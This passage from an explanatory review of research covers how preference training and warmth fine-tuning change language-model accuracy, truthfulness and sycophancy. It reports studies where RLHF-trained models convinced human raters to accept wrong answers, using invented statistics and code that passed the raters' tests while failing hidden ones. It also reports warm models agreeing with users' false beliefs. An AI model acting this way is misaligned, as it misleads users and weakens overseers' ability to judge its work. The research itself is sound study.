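| Recognizing that a wrong action is wrong | 31% fewer errors | SFT, then PPO or DPO |
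| Keeping personal information private | 12% more leaks | Mostly PPO or DPO |
| Continuing a provocative sentence without toxic language | No clear change | – |

These are relative changes. For example, the error rate on wrong actions fell from 56.8% to about 39%, a drop of 31%. A 25% fall on TruthfulQA would take a model from 40% correct to 30%. Guessing would score 20–25%.

A greater tendency to answer "yes" could explain both the improvement in ethics and the rise in stereotyping. Every action in the ethics test was wrong, so "yes" was always the correct answer, while every "yes" in the stereotype test counted as bias. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that preference data increased stereotyping by making the models more inclined to agree with users. Most of that increase came during SFT, but SFT used the answers raters preferred, so their preferences could already have had an effect.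 Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) observed that the usual combination of SFT and reinforcement learning often adds false claims.

Li and colleagues then tried to trace the changes to individual training examples. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's loss (its error) on a test example $z'$ would change if a training example $z$ had slightly more weight:

$$\mathcal{I}(z,z') = -\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)$$

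The two gradients show how changes to the model's parameters $\theta$ would affect the loss on each example. If similar changes would lower the loss on both examples, training on $z$ lowers the loss on $z'$, and $\mathcal{I}$ is negative. The matrix $H$ corrects for the curvature of the loss, but it has a row and a column for every parameter, so the researchers used an approximation.

Li and colleagues rescaled the estimates and averaged them into a contribution score between −1 and 1, which is positive if the training examples pushed the model in the direction it actually moved. For the effect of SFT on Pythia-6.9B's truthfulness, the average was only 0.021. They explain that a few examples had most of the influence, while the typical example had very little. They also picked out conversations that looked harmful, and the scores mostly matched their expectations.

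A developer could use such scores to remove harmful examples, but Li and colleagues did not retrain a model without those examples, so it is uncertain whether removing them would restore the lost accuracy. For PPO, they traced influence only on the reward model's scores because the method does not extend directly to the reinforcement-learning step.

### A rise in judged factuality

In a student-workshop paper, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) found higher factuality after preference training. They started with a Llama-7B model that had undergone SFT on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. They then trained it on about 20,000 further examples, roughly half from AlpacaFarm and half about safety.

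The researchers compared DPO and PPO with two other methods. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only a good-or-bad label for each answer, not a comparison between two answers. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) combines SFT and preference training in one step and needs no reference model. They also tested best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model.

The first three rows below give the share of answers that Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model, judged at least as factual as a reference answer. A separate classifier checked whether the original text supported the summaries. All the results were generated at a low temperature, so the models almost always chose their most probable words.

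| Test prompts | SFT | DPO | KTO | ORPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training prompts | 76.1% | 77.9% | 78.3% | 80.3% | 78.7% |
| AlpacaEval (general instructions) | 62.0% | 63.4% | 65.8% | 64.2% | 64.0% |
| Sequential instructions (harder) | 75.8% | 82.7% | 83.9% | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 83.0% | 82.8% | 82.9% | 82.9% | 82.0% |

Janiak and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO score highest on factual accuracy. The clearest support comes from the sequential instructions, where both score 7 or 8 points higher than SFT. The first three sets have between 533 and 1,033 prompts each, so differences below about 4 points could easily be due to chance.

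The table omits PPO because the paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for it at the same temperature. On the sequential instructions, PPO scores 74.5% in one set, slightly below SFT, and 84.2% in the other, about the same as KTO. The experiment therefore does not show whether PPO improved factuality.

The summaries are the closest to a test of factual precision, and no method beat SFT on them. At a higher temperature, which makes word choice more random, however, the SFT model's score fell to 75.8%, while the DPO and KTO models stayed above 80%. Preference training may have helped here by making unlikely words rarer, without teaching the model any new facts. Li and colleagues similarly found that their own models' outputs became more predictable after SFT, and usually more so after PPO or DPO.

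The other scores depend on what the judge counted as factual. Janiak and colleagues define factuality as both accuracy and completeness, which could favour longer answers. On prompts like those used in training, the share of answers at least as concise as the reference fell from 66% after SFT to 49% after DPO and 43% after KTO. In one published example, the judge compared two estimates of how long it takes to paint a room and rated "8–12 hours", with a remark about the painter's skill, as more factual than "Approximately 8 hours". That preference is reasonable, but the second answer contains no obvious falsehood.

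The judge's instructions also included an example about whether the word "dish" is related to "grass". One answer confidently says that it is and that "dish" once meant grass, while the other denies any direct link. The example marks the first answer as more factual, although it is false in English. The example may have been translated from a Slavic language in which the words are related. In a separate check, the judge's verdicts on factuality matched those of human experts 77.6% of the time.

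### Why the two studies disagree

The studies' different baselines explain more of their disagreement than the choice of base model, which explains little because both studies include Llama-7B. Most of the fall that Li and colleagues report happened between the base model and the SFT model. Janiak and colleagues compared their methods with an SFT model, so their experiment could not detect a similar fall. From SFT onward, the only difference is that Li and colleagues found a modest further loss and Janiak and colleagues found a modest gain.

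The training data also differ. An earlier language model wrote the hh-rlhf answers that Li and colleagues used for SFT, so their models may have learned to imitate its mistakes. Those conversations come from a general effort to make chatbots helpful and harmless, and contain few questions like those in TruthfulQA, so there is a mismatch between the training data and the test, called a distribution shift. Janiak and colleagues found their clearest gains on prompts much closer to the training data. The harder set, which they took from earlier work, is based on prompts of the same kind.

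The tests also measure different abilities. TruthfulQA covers popular misconceptions, and its multiple-choice version is scored against an answer key, so a model's wording can't affect the result. Most AlpacaFarm prompts are everyday requests, and an LLM judge may reward detail or confidence as well as truth. Both findings could therefore be correct, since preference training could make a model's answers to everyday requests more complete while making it more likely to choose a popular myth over the facts.

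InstructGPT's gain on TruthfulQA is harder to reconcile with the fall Li and colleagues found. Ouyang and colleagues scored answers the model wrote, so a refusal to answer could count as truthful. The multiple-choice version doesn't offer that option. They also used a far larger model and gave their labelers instructions about truthfulness.

### Answers that persuade without being right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured whether preference training changes people's ability to judge a model's answers, which neither study above did. People had little time to judge answers to hard questions, some written by models before RLHF and others after it.

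One task was reading comprehension. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired online, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage, but at about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) it was too long to read in full. The other task was programming. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgments and did not know which version of the model had produced an answer.

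The researchers trained the reading model with PPO on two reward models, one fitted to Chatbot Arena votes and the other to earlier human judgments of arguments about such passages. For programming, they had too few human judgments to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This resembled what raters did, but it is not preference training in the usual sense.

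| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8 → 48.2% | 46.7 → 70.2% |
| Reading, reward from judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9 → 58.5% | 41.0 → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3 → 45.7% | 29.6 → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed after RLHF. Raters approved more answers mainly because they accepted more wrong ones. With the second reward model on the reading task, the raters' error rate rose to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

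Raters remained careful after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540). But the outputs changed. Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often irrelevant or contradicted themselves. Afterwards they were more consistent, and some included invented statistics. The programs became harder to read but more often passed the tests that raters wrote. One program passed all of its rater's tests but only 27% of the benchmark's full set.

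Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness instead of a proxy for human approval. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled raters far less often. This suggests that the original rewards, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

### A flaw in the reading experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found that it cut passages off after a few hundred tokens during training, so the reading model received only a small part of each one. GPT-4o judged that about 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from the shortened passages. The reward models received none of the passage. The language model could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model could not recognize one, so training could reward little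 except a convincing argument. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model learned to pick the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version of the experiment but gave both models the full passage. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model but hid most of the passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage accounts for much of the improvement.

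This is the clearest case here of general preferences making a model more accurate. A reward model trained on ordinary votes, without an answer key, favoured correct answers once it could check them against the passage. Some of the gain may have come from ability Llama 3.1 already had, since it started no better than chance after what Chandna and colleagues describe as limited SFT.

A longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that cutting off long texts is common in widely used training software, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. They deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. Many real raters are in that position, but this does not explain why the language model itself should lack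 the passage. A model that cannot find the answer has no way to earn reward by being right.

In the human study, people still accepted more wrong answers from the trained model, even with the passage in front of them. But this is weak evidence that ordinary preference training has this effect when the model has the information needed to answer. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so we do not know whether their more accurate model's wrong answers were also more persuasive.

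The programming result is less affected. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But the critics would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The reward was also crude, since it was based on passing two simple tests, and a developer could use a fuller set.

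### Separating the causes

All of these experiments trained models released in 2024 or earlier, so the effect sizes may differ in current models. Each training stage is also worth examining separately, because in more recent work Yao and colleagues found one kind of sycophancy already present after SFT, while Liu, Miao and colleagues saw sycophancy rise in a small model during preference training.

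A before-and-after comparison measures the net effect of the dataset and the training method. This helps a developer decide whether to release the tuned model, but it does not identify which property of the data caused the change. The winning answers in hh-rlhf tend to agree more with users, but they also tend to be more truthful, and they contain slightly fewer hedges. Any of these differences could affect a TruthfulQA score, and some of their effects could cancel out.

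Changing one part of the process at a time gives better evidence about causes. For example, Wen and colleagues replaced the reward with true correctness, and Chandna and colleagues hid the passage again but kept the new model. Testing whether warmth itself reduces accuracy requires training on answers that differ in tone but make the same claims.

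## Experiments that change only the tone

Training a model to sound warmer can make it less accurate, but researchers disagree about how much of the loss comes from the warmth rather than the extra training. Ibrahim and colleagues found that models made many more errors after training on warm answers, but few or no extra errors after training on cold ones. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues found that training on answers with their original tone did as much damage as training on warm ones (*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, 2026). Both studies mainly use supervised fine-tuning rather than comparisons between answers, so they are only indirect evidence about preference training.

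### Training on warmer answers

Ibrahim and colleagues sampled 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 answers, from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations that ChatGPT users donated. The sample was split evenly across six kinds of request, such as factual questions, creative writing and advice. GPT-4o rewrote each answer in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts unchanged, and the researchers checked a sample of 50. They used the rewritten conversations for SFT on five models: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and with 70 billion parameters, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o.

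The original and warm models answered 500 questions from each of TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, and the 125 disinformation questions from MASK. They gave free-text answers, which GPT-4o graded. The researchers also rewrote MedQA's exam cases as ordinary messages, so "A 15-year-old boy presents with" might become "My brother, a 15-year-old".

Warm training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on the disinformation questions and 4.9 on TriviaQA. Ibrahim and colleagues quote one warm model's reply that endorsed coughing during a heart attack: "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief!"

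The researchers then added a sentence or two to each question to give it a personal context. In other versions, the user also stated a wrong answer. Regressions that adjust for the model and the question set give these average increases in errors:

| The user's message | Extra errors after warm training |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 points |
| With any of three emotions | 8.9 points |
| With sadness | 11.9 points |
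| With admiration for the model | 5.2 points |
| With a remark about how much the answer matters | 7.4 points |
| With a false belief | 11.0 points |

Anger, happiness and closeness to the model made no clear difference. When users stated a false belief, warm models' errors rose by 11 points, but most of this was a general loss of accuracy, because warm models also make more errors when the user states no belief. In the regression behind that figure, errors rose by 7.6 points without a false belief. The false belief itself added about 3.4 points, which reflects a greater tendency towards sycophancy.

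The rise of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract describes the worse cases, while the average is 7.4. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, lists the gap for each of 90 combinations of model and message type. About a third of the gaps reach 10 points, nearly all of them from Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B, and the largest is 27.5.

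| Model | Question alone | With a false belief | With sadness | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.2 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 4.8 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 13.2 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 6.9 |

The effect of sadness also varies by model. It widened the gap in both Llama models and Qwen-32B but narrowed it in Mistral-Small and GPT-4o. A developer could not use the average of 11.9 points to predict what would happen to a particular model.

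### Ruling out other causes

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so the researchers tested several explanations besides warmth. One was that the models had become less capable. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The exception was the smaller Llama, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports modest MMLU losses in all four models it tested, so warm training can reduce general knowledge.

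Where the scores did not fall, the models probably still had the knowledge but used it less reliably in conversation. One published answer fits this explanation. When asked which war without American participation had the most casualties, the warm GPT-4o named the Second World War, then added that the United States had played a significant role in it.

Answer length explains little of the gap. The warm models' answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter answers were slightly more likely to be wrong. After adjusting for length, warm training still raised the error rate by 7.0 points.

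The researchers excluded refusals from every test except the disinformation questions, which could also have distorted the comparison. The original Llama models declined about 5% of the MedQA prompts and the warm versions declined less than 0.5%, so the warm versions answered some questions that the originals had avoided. But these prompts are too few to explain a gap of 8.6 points on MedQA, and GPT-4o's refusals there hardly changed.

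In the most important control, cold training, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the warm answers to be direct, concise and unemotional, then trained the larger Llama, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o on them. Any facts lost when the answers were first made warm would therefore probably be missing from both versions.

The table gives accuracy for the two models with detailed results, averaged over the question sets. For the last column, the researchers left the original model unchanged and instructed it to be warm through a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message).

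| Model and message | Original | Warm training | Cold training | Warm system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion: question alone | 78% | 74% | 85% | 83% |
| Llama, 70 billion: with a false belief | 72% | 67% | 78% | 72% |
| Qwen-32B: question alone | 83% | 73% | 81% | 79% |
| Qwen-32B: with a false belief | 79% | 66% | 79% | 69% |

Cold training hardly changed Qwen-32B's accuracy and raised Llama's by 7 points on plain questions. The conversations are unlikely to have taught Llama much trivia or medicine, so the gain probably came from a change in how it answered. On plain questions, the warm and cold versions differed in accuracy by about 12 points for Llama and 8 for Qwen-32B. Ibrahim and colleagues report that cold GPT-4o also stayed close to the original. This is weaker evidence because they trained it at a lower learning rate than the warm version, so each example changed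 the model less.

This is strong evidence that the style of the training answers affected accuracy. It is less clear that warmth was responsible, because the cold answers were also more direct and concise. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets may differ in more than warmth. They also did not train a model on the original ChatGPT answers, so the experiment does not show the effect of fine-tuning on them.

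### A control with the original tone

Shi and colleagues supplied that missing control, using three versions of 15,870 ShareGPT conversations. The first kept ChatGPT's original answers, and the second had warm rewrites based on the instructions of Ibrahim and colleagues. In the third, the tone depended on the subject: direct for facts, mathematics and code; firm for correcting a user's mistake; professional for medicine, law and safety; and warm for emotional support. They trained three models with about 8 billion parameters each: the smaller Llama from the earlier study, Qwen3, and a Qwen3 model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1.

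The researchers suspected a distribution shift, since ShareGPT consists largely of long, varied conversations, while most of the tests use single factual or reasoning questions. To reduce the mismatch, they built a second dataset of 4,803 examples closer to the tests, many of them from the training portions of benchmarks such as GSM8K and MedQA. GPT-4o wrote two sets of answers to these prompts, one warm throughout and one with the tone chosen by domain.

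Each cell in the table gives the change from the untuned model for Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, in that order. The accuracy column gives the average change across TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, which both studies used. A language model scored empathy from 1 to 5 on answers to counselling questions.

| Training answers | Accuracy (points) | MASK honesty (points) | Empathy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT, original tone | −4 / −6 / −9 | −16 / +32 / −26 | −0.22 / −0.91 / −0.36 |
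| ShareGPT, warm | −6 / −6 / −5 | −8 / +34 / −11 | +0.81 / +0.05 / +0.94 |
| ShareGPT, tone by domain | −4 / −6 / −8 | +20 / +37 / +4 | −0.11 / −0.79 / −0.23 |
| Matched data, warm | 0 / −1 / −1 | −23 / −9 / −13 | +0.14 / −0.39 / +0.09 |
| Matched data, tone by domain | −2 / −1 / −3 | −8 / +20 / −6 | +0.10 / −0.26 / +0.03 |

Training on each of the three versions of the ShareGPT data lowered accuracy by about 6 points on average. The original answers also lowered math scores the most in two of the models, with GSM8K accuracy falling from 39% to 25% for Llama and from 82% to 55% for DeepSeek. In this experiment, a developer who compared only the untuned and warm models would have wrongly attributed the loss to warmth, since accuracy also fell without it.

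Warmth may still have had a small effect. For Llama and Qwen3, the warm version lost slightly more accuracy than the original-tone version, mostly on TriviaQA, where it scored 4 points lower for both models. With 500 questions, a difference of that size could be due to chance. The test also required nearly the exact wording of the expected answer, so a chattier reply could be marked wrong even if it was correct.

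### Mixed results on matched data

Warm training on the matched data reduced accuracy by less than 1 point on average. Shi and colleagues say this supports their explanation that the mismatch in the ShareGPT data, not warmth, caused most of the loss.

However, scores on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA also held up, even though none of the matched examples came from those tests. Something other than practice on similar questions must therefore have helped. The matched dataset was less than a third the size of the ShareGPT dataset, and its answers came from GPT-4o rather than from ChatGPT in 2023 or earlier. Because the experiment changed the subject matter, the amount of training and the source of the answers together, it cannot show which change protected accuracy.

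The models trained on the matched data were also less warm than those trained on the ShareGPT data. Llama's empathy score rose by 0.14 points instead of 0.81, and Qwen3's fell. The empathy test is narrow, with only 100 distinct questions, all about mental health. On a broader set of prompts, the warm models usually scored higher than the untuned ones, though often by small amounts. Warm training did less harm here, perhaps partly because it produced less warmth.

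Honesty fell in all three models after warm training on the matched data, with the largest drop in Llama, from 50% to 27%. The prompts press a model to write disinformation, such as an article claiming that NASA staged the moon landing. With 125 prompts, Llama's drop is very unlikely to be due to chance, although Qwen3's could be. This is closer to what Ibrahim and colleagues found, since their warm models also promoted more conspiracy theories.

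Choosing the tone by domain led to higher honesty than using a warm tone throughout, for every model and on both datasets. In the matched data, GPT-4o wrote both sets of answers to the same prompts, so the instructions about tone affected honesty. Tone itself may not be the only reason. GPT-4o wrote the answers from scratch, so an instruction to be firm with a mistaken user could have changed the claims as well as the wording. The matched data also had no version with a neutral tone, so the experiment cannot show how far honesty would have fallen without any warmth.

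On the matched data, choosing the tone by domain lowered Llama's score on a coding test from 43% to 32%, and it reduced factual accuracy slightly more than warm training did in two of the three models.

The study's sycophancy results provide little evidence about accuracy. In the test, the model gives opinions on philosophy, politics and language research after the user has stated a view, so most questions have no agreed answer. The untuned Llama already chose the user's view 96% of the time, so warm training could hardly increase the rate. The most successful training, which used matched data with the tone chosen by domain, reduced it to 90%.

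### Emotional messages

Shi and colleagues also built EMOFACT to test whether emotional messages reduce accuracy. They took 1,664 questions from ten of their tests and added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each one, making 13,312 emotional versions. They tested Llama and DeepSeek on these versions, both untuned and after training on the matched data.

The warm models did not show the large additional loss of accuracy that Ibrahim and colleagues found when users were sad. Emotional sentences lowered the warm Llama's accuracy by 5 points on TriviaQA and 1 point on MedQA, and did not change it on TruthfulQA. The untuned Llama lost 4 points on TriviaQA, so warm training made little difference there. But these models had gained little warmth, and the researchers did not test the warmer ones trained on ShareGPT. They also did not combine emotion with a false belief about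 a factual question, which produced the largest gap in the earlier study.

Scores fell most for the untuned Llama, which had no extra training. On open-ended medical reasoning, its score fell from 43% to 29%, and to 17% when the emotional sentence came after the question. It sometimes directed users to crisis support instead of answering. After training on the matched data, with either tone, the score fell by only about 4 points.

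Emotional sentences raised honesty scores on MASK in all six versions of the models, by 5 to 24 points. Shi and colleagues suggest that emotion may prompt a more careful kind of response. A simpler possibility is that the models more often failed to write the requested article. A model that answered a distressed user with crisis resources would score as honest, since MASK does not count evasion as lying.

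### Why the controls disagree

Shi and colleagues conclude that distribution shift, rather than warmth, is the root cause of the loss. They do not discuss the cold control, which is the main evidence against that conclusion. The cold models were also trained on ShareGPT conversations and given the same general kind of tests, but they did not lose accuracy. So a mismatch between conversations and tests cannot have been enough to cause the loss in that experiment.

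The two controls differ in several ways besides tone:

| | Cold control | Original-tone control |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,617, seen twice | 15,870, seen once |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 for the open models | 0.00002 |
| Training answers | ChatGPT's, rewritten twice by GPT-4o | ChatGPT's, unchanged |
| Models | Llama 70 billion, Qwen-32B, GPT-4o | Three models of about 8 billion |
| Main factual tests | Free text, graded by GPT-4o | Multiple choice or matching words |

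**Amount of training.** The original-tone models processed about five times as many conversations, at twice the learning rate. Longer training on data unlike the tests can make a model lose more of its earlier skills. Shorter training could also explain the better results on the matched data, which took about 150 updates instead of nearly 500. Training on 1,617 of the unaltered conversations would test this directly, but neither team did so.

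**Source of the answers.** A model trained to imitate ChatGPT's old answers may also learn their mistakes, as Li and colleagues' models may have done with the answers in hh-rlhf. Having GPT-4o rewrite the answers could reduce this risk if it tidied or corrected them despite its instructions to keep the content. The warm ShareGPT answers in the later study were also rewrites, so a gain in accuracy from rewriting could have hidden a loss from warmth. Training on neutral paraphrases by GPT-4o as well would separate the two effects.

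The original answers were also a poor match for DeepSeek, which normally reasons at length before answering. Training it on conversations without that reasoning may have weakened this tendency, which could explain why its performance in mathematics fell so much.

Smaller models may be easier to damage. The 8-billion-parameter Llama, which appears in both studies, was the only model to lose much on MMLU after warm training in the earlier one. Ibrahim and colleagues did not give it cold training, so no model received both controls.

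In the earlier study, warm training reduced accuracy in free conversation but left multiple-choice scores mostly unchanged. Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for TruthfulQA and MedQA, so they may have missed this kind of harm. The original-tone control did lower multiple-choice scores, by 9 points on TruthfulQA for both Llama and Qwen3, which suggests more general damage.

The format of the test can have a large effect. The same untuned Llama scored 77% on GSM8K when Ibrahim and colleagues had it work through each problem step by step, and 39% when Shi and colleagues told it to answer directly and concisely. Shi and colleagues' instructions also forbade emotional language. The warm models probably received these instructions too, because the untuned Llama's scores in the training comparison match its scores under them on ten of eleven tests. The warm models may therefore have behaved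 less warmly during the factual tests than they would have with ordinary users.

The best explanation is that the studies found two different problems. Heavy fine-tuning on poorly matched conversations can damage a small model whatever the tone, and training on warm examples can also leave a model less accurate in conversation than training on cold ones. The original-tone control shows that not all of the loss can be attributed to warmth, but it does not explain why the warm models were less accurate than the cold ones.

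To measure how much each problem contributes, researchers would need to train large and small models on the original conversations, a neutral paraphrase, a warm version and a cold version, then test every model in both free text and multiple choice.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure warmth. Shi and colleagues found that the automatic warmth score used by Ibrahim and colleagues agreed with human judgments of empathy in only 31% of comparisons. It did no better than chance when two answers were equally long, and it usually rated a short neutral answer higher than a longer empathetic one. This could be a problem because the warm models gave shorter answers. But Ibrahim and colleagues also had human ratings of warmth, so their main experiment does not depend on the automatic score alone.

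### Warmth by system prompt

A system prompt changes a model's tone without further training, so distribution shift during training cannot explain its effects. Such prompts also sometimes reduce accuracy. In tests by Ibrahim and colleagues, a warm prompt lowered Qwen-32B's accuracy by 4 points on plain questions and by 9 on questions that included a false belief. The larger Llama's accuracy rose 4 points on plain questions but fell nearly 4 when the user was both sad and mistaken.

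Shi and colleagues tested the smaller Llama and GPT-4o-mini with the same warm prompt and with a minimal prompt that asked for accuracy and forbade emotional language. With the warm prompt, Llama's score fell from 74% to 58% on TruthfulQA and from 55% to 43% on MedQA. Both tests are multiple-choice, so chattier wording cannot easily explain the losses. However, Llama's GSM8K score rose from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the longer prompt encouraged it to work through the problems. GPT-4o-mini's clearest loss was on TriviaQA, from 73% to 62%, but that test penalizes unexpected wording.

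Other prompts improved tone and accuracy together. One told the models to put accuracy first and be supportive where appropriate, without agreeing with false claims. Compared with the minimal prompt, it raised Llama's score from 74% to 80% on TruthfulQA and from 55% to 59% on MedQA, and its empathy score from 3.47 to 3.78. GPT-4o-mini improved by smaller amounts on all three. The minimal prompt had forbidden emotional language, which makes the gain in empathy less impressive, but the result still shows that a warmer tone doesn't always reduce accuracy.

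*FIGS* (2026) reports a related trade-off in tests of eight newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A prompt that put accuracy first made all of them less sycophantic, but it also made most of them more likely to withhold support that the user deserved. The researchers also tested four chatbots with a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth, and two of them still withheld deserved support more often. Developers who use such prompts therefore have to check that the model hasn't become needlessly cold.

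### A reward for empathy

The experiment closest to preference training is a single reinforcement-learning run that Shi and colleagues describe as preliminary. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 prompts in which a person describes an emotional situation. For each prompt, the model wrote eight responses, each a short analysis of the person's feelings followed by a reply. The GRPO algorithm then shifted the model towards the responses that scored better than the rest.

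Another language model, GLM-4-9B, rated three aspects of empathy: whether the analysis understood the person ($e_1$), whether the reply was well and warmly expressed ($e_2$), and whether it met the person's unspoken need ($e_3$). The reward combined these ratings with a rating of general quality, $b$, and a penalty for replies longer than 768 tokens:

$$R = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{e_1}+\frac{1}{e_2}+\frac{1}{e_3}} + 0.5\,b - 0.001\,\max(0,\,L-768)$$

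$L$ is the length in tokens. The first term is a harmonic mean, which stays low if any of the three ratings is low, so a reply could not earn a high score through warm phrasing alone. The quality rating included accuracy, but GLM-4-9B had no reference answers to check against.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy (1–5) | 3.59 | 3.92 |
| TriviaQA | 35% | 29% |
| MASK honesty | 26% | 20% |
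| TruthfulQA | 77% | 77% |
| MedQA | 61% | 63% |
| GSM8K | 87% | 87% |

Empathy rose while factual recall and honesty fell, as one would expect if the reward favoured warmth at the expense of truth, but the evidence is weak. The fall in honesty amounts to about 8 of 125 prompts and could easily be due to chance. The fall on TriviaQA is harder to dismiss, but it may have occurred partly because the test requires particular wording, and scores on the other factual tests did not fall. The experiment used one model and one training run, so it can't show how much the results would vary between runs.

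The run also had no control with a reward unrelated to empathy, so it does not show whether the warmth caused the loss or whether any training on these emotional prompts would have done the same. The SFT studies had conflicting results on this question.

The experiment also differs from ordinary RLHF in that the reward came from a language model's ratings of empathy rather than people's overall choices. With human raters, the loss of accuracy could be larger, because they often miss errors, or smaller, because they give some weight to truth. Shi and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with more models and with rewards that score empathy and correctness together.

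## Experiments that train on preferences for accuracy

Preference training can make a model considerably more accurate when a fact check determines which answer is preferred. The training method stays the same, but the preferred answer is the one with the lower error rate, regardless of what people think of its tone. The gains are most reliable on questions like those used in training, and some of them come from giving less information. Most of these experiments measured accuracy more carefully than style, so the training's effect on tone is less certain.

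### The basic recipe

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, built preference pairs without human judgments. A language model wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. GPT-3.5 split each biography into individual claims, and a smaller fact-checking model judged whether the person's Wikipedia article supported each one. For every pair of biographies of the same person, the researchers marked the one with the larger share of supported claims as preferred.

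One of their examples is the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. Suppose the model writes these two answers about him:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris in 1955. He plays the cello. He studied at Yale." | "Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris. He plays the flute. His career began at the age of ten." |
| True claims | Paris, 1955, cello | Paris |
| False claims | Yale | Flute, age ten |
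| Precision | 3/4 = 75% | 1/3 = 33% |

Answer A wins, and DPO raises its probability relative to that of answer B. This trains the model to say that Ma plays the cello rather than the flute, but DPO treats each answer as a whole, so the false claim about Yale also tends to become more likely. Another weakness is that an answer that said only "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" would have beaten both of the others, with a precision of 100%.

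Ten biographies make 45 pairs per person, or about 13,000 in all before the removal of ties. Tian and colleagues built a similar dataset from questions about 150 medical conditions. They first ran SFT on all the sampled answers and then DPO on the pairs. The table gives results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, on people and conditions that were not in the training data:

| Model | Biographies: true / false claims | Precision | Medical answers: true / false claims | Precision |
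|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat (ordinary RLHF) | 19.0 / 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 63.6% |
| DPO, Wikipedia check | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |
| DPO, model's own confidence | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4% |

With the Wikipedia check, the model made more true claims and far fewer false ones than after SFT. The researchers had used the same kind of checker to choose the preferred answers and to grade the results, so they also asked people to check answers from a Llama 1 model trained in the same way. In these human checks, precision rose from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical questions. The method also worked on Llama 2 Chat, which had already been through ordinary RLHF. Its precision on biographies rose from 74.8% to 83.1%, and it made slightly more true claims.

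The method in the last row of the table needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and a language model answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of replies that give the most common answer. That answer need not match the claim, so a claim that Yo-Yo Ma plays the flute would score well if the model reliably answered "the cello". The method therefore mainly favours biographies that keep to subjects on which the model answers consistently. Zhang and colleagues instead give the model extra training in judging its own answers, then ask it directly whether each claim is true. Their method produced more precise biographies than the one based on repeated answers.

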